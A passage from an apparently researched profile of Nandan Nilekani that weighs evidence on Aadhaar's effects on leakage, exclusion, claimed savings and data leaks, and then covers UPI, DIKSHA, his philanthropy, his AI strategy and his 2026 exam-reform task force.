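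Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call this a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and they object that the other team advertised it as proof that Aadhaar cuts corruption. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that they should have said more clearly that the reconciliation result didn't come from the randomised part of the study, but they still defend it. Deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, to which the policy didn't apply, showed no such drop. Just before the policy began, dealers' estimates of the future bribe for a shop licence were also 72% lower in the early areas than in the later ones, which suggests that dealers in the early areas expected less to steal.

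I find the fall in leakage convincing, but it lasted only a few months, and about half of the saving came at the expense of the poor. Muralidharan and colleagues also estimate that starting every dealer at zero would have reduced leakage without hurting households on average. That estimate is the best argument for the policy, although Jharkhand didn't start dealers at zero.

Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that people hadn't linked to Aadhaar, calling them fakes. The state deleted about 6% of cards in the ten study districts between October 2016 and May 2018. The Wire reports that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households, which means roughly one genuine household in twenty lost its card. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family's card had been cancelled, died in September 2017 after going hungry. State officials blamed malaria. Khera counts more than twenty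 deaths in Jharkhand among people who lost their rations because of Aadhaar problems, though it is rarely possible to prove that the loss caused a death.

National surveys give different figures for how common exclusion is. RUPE's *Spurious Claims of Giant Fiscal Savings; Grim Realities*, from a left-wing research group in Mumbai, cites a 2019 election survey in which 28% of households with ration cards said they had at some time gone without grain because of Aadhaar. In another survey that year, 92% of people said they were satisfied with Aadhaar, and only about 5% of ration users blamed it for a refusal at their latest attempt. Both exclusion figures can be true, because occasional fingerprint failures would affect many more people over time than at any single attempt.

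### Did Aadhaar save two billion dollars?

Nilekani told NDTV in 2016 that the government had "saved two billion dollars" by using Aadhaar for cooking gas subsidies. Under the old system, families bought gas cylinders below the market price, and some dealers sold the cheap cylinders to restaurants. Under the new system, everyone paid the market price and the government sent the subsidy to the family's bank account, so dealers no longer had cheap cylinders to divert.

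Officials reached totals of about this size in two ways. The petroleum ministry took 33.4 million blocked gas connections, assumed each would have claimed its full quota of 12 cylinders a year, and multiplied by an average subsidy of 366 rupees:

33.4 million × 12 × 366 rupees ≈ 147 billion rupees, or about 2.4 billion dollars

Arvind Subramanian, the government's chief economic adviser, instead started from an estimated fall of about a quarter in sales of subsidised cylinders and arrived at a figure of about two billion dollars.

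The ministry's assumption was generous. Families used about six cylinders a year on average, and many of the blocked connections were inactive, so they cost nothing. Officials had also found most of the invalid connections by comparing names and addresses, before Aadhaar was used. The subsidy itself shrank when oil prices collapsed. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that spending on the subsidy fell by 233 billion rupees in April to December 2015 compared with a year earlier, but only about 18 billion of this came from selling fewer subsidised cylinders.

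| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum ministry | Blocked connections at full quota, 2014–15 | $2.4 billion a year |
| Subramanian | Lower sales, at the earlier subsidy | about $2 billion a year |
| National auditor | Fewer subsidised cylinders, April to December 2015 | about $270 million |
| International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian research group | Savings in 2015–16 | $18 million |

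Khera objects more broadly that officials credit biometrics with every drop in the number of recipients, including the removal of people who were entitled to help. She and Drèze add in *Aadhaar's $11-billion question* (2018) that Aadhaar was only one part of the gas reform, and that paying subsidies into bank accounts can reduce cheating with or without Aadhaar.

Subramanian and a co-author replied that their number was a potential saving, which depended on the price of gas and on the scheme covering the whole country. They conceded that some of the lost sales might have been to genuine customers. This is a fair defence of the estimate, and an early trial of the scheme did cut purchases of subsidised cylinders by 11 to 14%. But a potential saving doesn't support Nilekani's claim that the money had already been saved.

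The claimed savings grew anyway. In October 2017 Nilekani told a World Bank panel that removing fakes and duplicates "alone has saved the government $9 billion", according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI chairman says Aadhaar helped government save $9B*. By March 2023 the government claimed savings of 3.49 trillion rupees from direct payments "and other governance reforms". RUPE points out that for most schemes, the government doesn't disclose how it calculates the savings.

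The World Bank had put potential savings at 11 billion dollars a year, but its source was an estimate of India's total spending on major cash transfers. When Khera pointed this out, the Bank kept the figure and wrote a new footnote, in which it applied the results of two local studies to 70 to 100 billion dollars of spending. Dreze and Khera found that this spending included roads, bridges and wildlife. The government still cited the 11 billion dollar figure in the Supreme Court.

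### The auditor and the leaks

The same auditor published a report on UIDAI itself in April 2022. UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, which was only about 0.04% of the total but far more than the few thousand implied by the 2012 accuracy test. The auditor blamed poor-quality fingerprints and iris scans. UIDAI answered that deduplication was 99.9% accurate and slightly less so when the biometrics were poor, which largely concedes the point. The auditor also criticised UIDAI for taking people's word that they lived in India, for giving numbers to small children without taking biometrics, and for not making sure that its partners' devices couldn't store personal data.

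Most of the known data exposures happened outside UIDAI's central database. In May 2017 the Centre for Internet and Society estimated that four government websites had published around 130 million Aadhaar numbers, many of them with bank details. UIDAI said other agencies had posted the numbers. It had the pages taken down and suggested that the researchers might have obtained some of the data by hacking.

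In January 2018 a reporter for the *Tribune*, a newspaper in northern India, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees for a login that gave access to the name, address, photograph and phone number behind any Aadhaar number. UIDAI said that somebody had misused a search tool meant for handling complaints and that the biometrics were safe. It also named the reporter in a police complaint, which drew more attention to the story. Within days it announced a temporary 16-digit number that people could give out instead of their own. That September *HuffPost India* reported on a software patch that let unauthorised operators enrol people. UIDAI called the report incorrect, saying its servers checked every enrolment again.

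In October 2023 a seller offered records said to cover 815 million Indians, including Aadhaar numbers, apparently from Covid-19 testing data. The government responds to such reports by saying that nobody has breached the central database. That may well be true, but it doesn't help people whose details leak from somewhere else. Police have arrested gangs that copied fingerprints from land records, made rubber casts of them and emptied bank accounts through village agents. In 2023 UIDAI added a check that the scanner is reading a live finger.

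### Nilekani's replies

Nilekani argues that Aadhaar's design limits surveillance. He says UIDAI holds little information about anyone and doesn't learn why a bank or shop wants to check a number, whereas phone companies and internet firms record where people go and whom they talk to. Four of the five judges in 2018 broadly accepted this argument. Nilekani also says he asked the prime minister for a data protection law as early as 2010, and he welcomed the 2018 judgment because the scrutiny had produced a "better and stronger Aadhaar", according to Open's *Nandan Nilekani, the Plumber & the Platform*.

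On exclusion, Nilekani replies that before Aadhaar, a labourer without papers couldn't open a bank account, and nobody counted such people as excluded by technology. The share of Indian adults with an account rose from 53% in 2014 to 79% in 2017. He also argues that if a state cancels ration cards without checking, the state is at fault. Research partly supports him. In Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and colleagues found that biometric smartcards reduced leakage and made things easier for recipients, partly because staff could override a failed match. In Jharkhand, where the state wanted to save money, staff had no such power in practice.

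I think this works as a defence of biometrics, but less well as a defence of how Nilekani built Aadhaar. UIDAI had left the fallback for failed fingerprints to other agencies, and it didn't issue detailed instructions against turning people away until October 2017, after Santoshi Kumari's death. The bank accounts are weaker evidence than they seem. Khera notes that almost half had no deposit or withdrawal in the previous year, and the government was also promoting bank accounts in other ways. The reply about surveillance covers what UIDAI can see, but Chandrachud was worried about what others can do once they all store the same number.

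Nilekani did not always welcome debate about Aadhaar. Khera quotes him as saying that one way to deal with opposition was to work "below the radar", and in 2018 he blamed an orchestrated campaign for the bad press. By then, a co-founder of iSPIRT, a volunteer group allied with the project, had apologised for attacking critics from anonymous accounts. When *Time* asked in 2024 about starvation deaths, Nilekani didn't discuss the cases and wrote that Aadhaar "has benefited over a billion Indians in many ways".

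### Aadhaar in 2026

Nearly every adult in India now has an Aadhaar number. UIDAI handled about 27 billion authentications in the year to March 2025, or about 74 million a day. Its new phone app passed 50 million downloads in August 2026, Open reports. More than 200 organisations have signed up for offline checks, which let people prove who they are while revealing less about themselves.

India passed a data protection law in 2023, thirteen years after Nilekani says he asked for one. It lets the government exempt its own agencies, and the rules of November 2025 gave organisations 18 months to meet most of their duties. Since January 2024 the government has required Aadhaar-based payment for wages on its rural jobs scheme, and researchers and officials still disagree about how many workers lost their place on the rolls because of it.

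The oldest dispute, over Aadhaar and citizenship, resurfaced in 2025 when the Election Commission revised the voter rolls in Bihar. The commission at first refused to accept Aadhaar because non-citizens can have an Aadhaar number. That September, the Supreme Court ordered it to accept the number as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. UIDAI had left citizenship out of Aadhaar so that people without papers could enrol, and millions of them now needed other documents to show that they could vote.

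## Shared software, schooling, philanthropy and examination reform since 2014

After losing the election, Nilekani held no government office for several years. He influenced public systems through money, advice and the engineers he had recruited for Aadhaar, some of whom joined a group called iSPIRT.

### iSPIRT and India Stack

Sharad Sharma, who had run Yahoo's research arm in India, founded the Indian Software Product Industry Round Table (iSPIRT) in 2013 with other software entrepreneurs. They thought that Nasscom, the industry's trade association, mainly represented outsourcing companies such as Infosys, and they wanted a group to represent firms that sell their own software. iSPIRT is a non-profit staffed mostly by volunteers with jobs elsewhere, who write technical specifications, explain them to start-ups and try to persuade officials to adopt them.

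Indian newspapers usually call Nilekani a mentor to iSPIRT, which seems about right, since he neither founded nor ran it. His stronger link to it was through people like Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's chief architect, and Sanjay Jain, another UIDAI veteran, who both volunteered there.

From about 2015, iSPIRT promoted the name India Stack for a set of systems that software can use one after another. Someone applying for a small loan can prove their identity with Aadhaar, fetch a certificate from DigiLocker (the government's online document store), let the lender see their bank records, sign the contract electronically and receive the money on their phone. Government agencies and regulated companies, not iSPIRT, run these systems, though iSPIRT volunteers helped design several.

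### One payment through UPI

The most successful part of India Stack is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts. A customer can use it to pay a vegetable seller 80 rupees even if the two use different banks and payment apps.

1. She scans the seller's printed code, which contains a payment address. The address works like an email address and hides the account number.
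2. She types the amount and a secret PIN. Her phone encrypts the PIN so that the app can't read it.
3. The app's partner bank passes the request to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which finds out which account belongs to the seller's address.
4. NPCI asks the customer's bank for the money. The bank checks the PIN and takes 80 rupees from her account.
5. NPCI tells the seller's bank to add 80 rupees to his, and both phones show that the payment has gone through.

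All this takes a few seconds, and the banks later settle the totals they owe one another. Before UPI, people who kept money in one company's mobile wallet generally couldn't pay someone who used another's. With UPI, any approved app can reach an account at any participating bank, and the seller needs only a printed code.

In December 2025, Indians made about 21.6 billion UPI payments, roughly 700 million a day, worth about 28 trillion rupees in total. The average payment was about 1,300 rupees, or 14 dollars.

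NPCI, a company that the central bank and commercial banks set up in 2008, built UPI and launched it in April 2016. A. P. Hota ran NPCI at the time, and Dilip Asbe, who later succeeded him, led much of the work. Varma and other iSPIRT volunteers helped design the interfaces. Nilekani advised NPCI on innovation and promoted UPI to bankers and politicians, but he did not invent it. In 2019 he chaired a central bank committee on how to spread digital payments.

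Government policy, as well as good design, contributed to UPI's growth. In November 2016 the government abruptly cancelled most of the country's banknotes, and UPI payments rose from about 100,000 in October to 2 million in December. Since 2020 the government has barred banks from charging shops for ordinary UPI payments. Shopkeepers like this, but banks and app companies have to cover the cost with subsidies and income from other business.

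India has since promoted this approach abroad under the name digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems on which governments and companies build their own services. During India's G20 presidency in 2023, Nilekani co-chaired a task force on the subject with Amitabh Kant, the government's G20 negotiator.

### Who chose the volunteers?

Critics object that nobody elected iSPIRT's volunteers, who helped shape public systems from which private companies profit. Some people moved from public work to private business. Srikanth Nadhamuni, UIDAI's former head of technology, went on to run Khosla Labs, which sold Aadhaar authentication services to businesses. In 2017 Nilekani co-founded Fundamentum, a venture capital fund that invests in Indian technology companies. No one has shown that either move broke a rule, but each gave a designer of public systems a financial interest in the businesses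 that might grow around them.

iSPIRT damaged its own case in 2017. Anonymous Twitter accounts had been abusing critics of Aadhaar, and Kiran Jonnalagadda, a programmer and privacy campaigner who was one of the targets, traced one of them to Sharma's phone number. Sharma first denied involvement. In May, after an internal inquiry, he apologised for a "lapse of judgment" and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The inquiry also acknowledged an organised effort inside iSPIRT to answer Aadhaar's detractors.

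On the broader charge, iSPIRT replies that its volunteers receive no government pay, that any company may use the specifications, and that public bodies make the final decisions. UPI gives this reply some support, because a group trying to rig the system for small Indian software firms is unlikely to have chosen the result. The companies that have gained most are PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google. Their apps together handled more than 80% of UPI payments in 2025.

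But open specifications don't determine who decides what to build or who hears about it first. Volunteers may have no contract for an auditor to read, as paid consultants do, and this is a real gap in accountability for systems that hundreds of millions of people have to use.

### EkStep and DIKSHA

Nilekani and Rohini Nilekani, a writer and philanthropist, put 10 million dollars into a new education charity, EkStep, around the start of 2015. They founded it with Shankar Maruwada, who had run marketing for Aadhaar. They wanted to reach 200 million children within five years.

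EkStep began with an app on which young children practised reading and arithmetic through games. Reaching 200 million children this way would have been slow, because Indian states run their own schools, in many languages and with their own textbooks, and the charity would have had to persuade the states one at a time. EkStep turned to writing software that others could build on. The result, Sunbird, is open-source code for storing lessons, running courses and recording how people use them. A state can copy it for free and fill it with its own material.

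The education ministry launched its school platform, DIKSHA, on Sunbird in September 2017. States print codes beside textbook chapters, and pupils who scan a code with a phone get videos or exercises for that chapter. Teachers also take training courses on the platform.

DIKSHA is widely used. The ministry has counted more than five billion learning sessions and well over 100 million completed courses, many by teachers whose departments told them to take the training. These figures measure activity, but one pupil can account for hundreds of sessions, and a teacher can finish a course without teaching any differently.

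There is no good public evidence that pupils learn more because of DIKSHA. The Annual Status of Education Report, a large survey of rural children, found that 44.2% of fifth-graders in government schools could read a second-grade text in 2018. The share fell to 38.5% in 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools, and recovered to 44.8% in 2024. The closures and a national reading campaign both affected these results, so DIKSHA's effect can't be isolated from them. A trial that introduced the platform in some schools first could have measured its effect, much as the Jharkhand study did for fingerprint checks.

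The platform has had privacy problems too. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that its app could collect children's precise locations. In 2023 *Wired* reported that an unprotected server had exposed personal details of more than a million teachers and nearly 600,000 pupils.

### Philanthropy and two more books

In November 2017 Nandan and Rohini Nilekani signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. They were already large donors, having given about 50 crore rupees in the early 2010s to the Indian Institute for Human Settlements, which trains people to plan and run cities. In June 2023 Nilekani gave IIT Bombay 315 crore rupees (about 38 million dollars), fifty years after he arrived there as a student. He had already given it 85 crore, so his gifts to the institute totalled 400 crore. The Hurun list of Indian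 donors for 2024 credited him with giving 307 crore rupees in a year, and Rohini Nilekani with another 154 crore.

In 2022 the couple gave 36 crore rupees to AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras that builds language technology for India. Most Indian languages have far less digital text than English, so software handles them badly. AI4Bharat collects recordings and translations, trains models on them and gives the results away. Its IndicTrans2 model, released in 2023, translates between English and all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution. The gift was small compared with the others, but it may turn out to be among the most useful, because companies had little commercial reason to pay for data in the smaller languages.

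Nilekani wrote two more books. In *Rebooting India* (2015), he and Viral Shah, a computer scientist who had worked on Aadhaar, argue that small teams that work like start-ups could rebuild about a dozen government functions, including subsidies, taxes, road tolls and the courts. They think this would save at least a trillion rupees a year. The book is persuasive about clumsy procedures but takes the savings from Aadhaar for granted.

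Nilekani wrote *The Art of Bitfulness* (2022), a book about distraction, with Tanuj Bhojwani, an iSPIRT volunteer. They argue that willpower is a poor defence against apps designed to hold attention. They advise readers to set up separate devices or accounts for focused work, messages and browsing, and they want people to have more control over the data companies hold about them.

### Should India build AI models or use them?

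In August 2026 Nilekani argued that the value in AI will move from the models to the applications people build on them, so India should aim to lead in using AI. He had held much the same view since at least 2024, when he told a conference in Bengaluru to leave large language models to the "big boys" of Silicon Valley. Training the best models costs billions of dollars, and a country with limited money may well do more good by spending it on applications, such as one that gives farmers advice in Telugu.

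The serious objection to Nilekani's AI strategy is that it would make India dependent on foreign companies. If an Indian health service runs on an American model, the model's owner can raise the price, withdraw access or launch a competing service. Nilekani's own record strengthens this objection. UPI serves Indian interests even though foreign companies own the leading apps, because an Indian institution controls the underlying payment system. His AI strategy would leave foreign companies in control of the underlying models. India could instead run models that anyone can download, but it would still rely on foreign companies to keep releasing good ones.

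The government is doing some of both. In 2025 it picked Sarvam AI to build a large Indian model. Sarvam's founders are Vivek Raghavan, who worked on Aadhaar, and Pratyush Kumar, who co-founded AI4Bharat.

### The examination task force

Nilekani's latest public assignment followed the May 2026 leak of the paper for NEET-UG, the entrance exam for Indian medical colleges. Millions of candidates had to retake the exam, which had already had a leak scandal in 2024. A youth movement calling itself the Cockroach Janta Party (*janta* means "people") protested for 36 days, until the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned on 25 July. Times Higher Education's *Education task force formed in India after minister resigns* (2026) describes this as the first resignation forced by public pressure in Modi's 12 years in office.

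Modi announced the task force the next day. According to The Pioneer's *PM Modi announces Nandan Nilekani-led task force on exam reforms* (2026), he promised to implement its suggestions as soon as the report arrived. The other five members are:

- S. Somanath, former head of the Indian space agency
- Tapan Deka, former director of the Intelligence Bureau, the domestic spy agency
- V. Kamakoti, director of IIT Madras
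- Anita Karwal, a former education secretary
- Amrit Lal Meena, a civil servant with experience in logistics

Times Higher Education notes that only Kamakoti has worked in an academic institution. Karwal has experience with exams, though, as she chaired the national school board in 2018, when some of its exam papers leaked.

The Nilekani-led task force is to recommend changes to the conduct, security, design and governance of public exams (Gupta, 2026, *Nandan Nilekani-led task force seeks suggestions on public exam reforms*). These exams include those of the National Testing Agency (NTA), the government body that runs NEET. The public sent more than 50,000 suggestions.

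Hindustan Times' *Nilekani panel's mandate largely overlaps Radhakrishnan committee's NTA reform report* (2026) found that an earlier committee had already covered most of the Nilekani panel's mandate. The government appointed that committee after the 2024 leak, under K. Radhakrishnan, another former head of the space agency. It drew on more than 37,000 responses from students and parents and made 101 recommendations, according to Outlook India's *From Radhakrishnan To Nilekani, Why India Is Revisiting NEET Reforms* (2026). One recommendation was to move NEET at least partly onto computers and hold it in phases.

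The Congress party, for which Nilekani once stood for parliament, called the task force a "damage control exercise". Its spokesman Jairam Ramesh cited a newspaper's count that 27 of the 101 recommendations had not been carried out, and said the NTA had gone two years without a full-time director general. He predicted in The Pioneer's *Congress slams govt on Nandan Nilekani panel report, cites past failures* (2026) that the new report "will also gather dust".

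The timing makes the charge of damage control hard to deny, though a committee formed for political reasons can still give good advice. Ramesh's point about implementation is more serious, and there is support for it beyond Congress's word. In June, before the protests had forced anyone out, a parliamentary committee asked the NTA to publish a timetable for implementing the 2024 recommendations, as Chettri (2026) reports in *NTA must publish 'implementation roadmap' for reforms recommended by HLCE*.

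At the Bloomberg forum in October, Nilekani said that a finished question paper is worth stealing because everyone will sit the same one. He would keep a "massive bank of questions" and assemble the paper at the last minute. According to webindia123's *Nandan Nilekani pitches for AI generated question papers* (2026), somebody then asked whether AI might write papers on the day, and he agreed that it might, although headlines said he had proposed the idea.

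The difference matters. NEET has 180 questions. If the bank holds 18,000 and a thief sells 1,000 of them, a buyer can expect to meet only about 10 in the exam:

180 × 1,000 ÷ 18,000 = 10

The question bank makes theft less profitable, and experts can check every question in advance. If AI writes the questions on the morning of the exam, there is little to steal, but experts have little time to check them. In 2024, a single NEET physics question that people had written and reviewed had two defensible answers, which changed the marks of about 400,000 candidates.

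Nilekani also wants every exam to be taken on computers. He said India has 150,000 "locations" where a young person can take such a test. He probably meant seats, since the national engineering entrance exam, which is already on computers, tests roughly that many people per session. At that capacity, NEET's more than two million candidates would need about 15 sessions, each with different questions.

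The NTA would then have to compare marks from easier and harder papers. For the engineering exam it ranks candidates within their own session, so someone who beats 99% of that session scores 99. This is fair only if every session draws equally strong candidates. The differences are usually small, but even small ones decide who gets a place to study medicine. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the postgraduate version of NEET to use one session instead of two, which it thought would be arbitrary, so fifteen sessions would be harder to defend.

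Computers may also put some candidates at a disadvantage. After meeting Karnataka's chief minister on 20 November, Nilekani warned that computerised recruitment exams must not create difficulties for rural or poor candidates. The New Indian Express' *Nandan Nilekani-led panel to submit report on exam reforms in December* (2026) adds that the panel's report will discuss whether to decentralise recruitment exams again. More test centres and free practice sessions would help candidates who have rarely used a computer, but the government would have to pay for both.

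Better software won't fix the NTA's staffing either. The Supreme Court, which is hearing petitions about NEET, told the government in September that the agency needs permanent staff and fewer officials on loan from other departments. The government's lawyer conceded that the government had only partly solved this, according to The New Indian Express' *NEET reforms* (2026). Nilekani built Aadhaar with a small agency and many outside contractors. That model is riskier for exams because each extra person who handles the questions could sell them.

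The task force originally had three months. The government told the court to expect an interim report by the end of September, but none seems to have become public. Business Standard's *Centre extends tenure of Nandan Nilekani-led exam reform panel till January* (2026) reports that the final deadline is now January 2027. Nilekani said in November that the report was nearly finished and would be ready in December, and it had not appeared by 5 December.

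After the leak, the government promised to hold NEET on computers from 2027. The exam takes place in May and preparations start at least five or six months earlier, so the delay may mean that next year's candidates sit it on paper again, according to Hindustan Times' *NEET-UG 2027 may remain in pen-and-paper mode* (2026).
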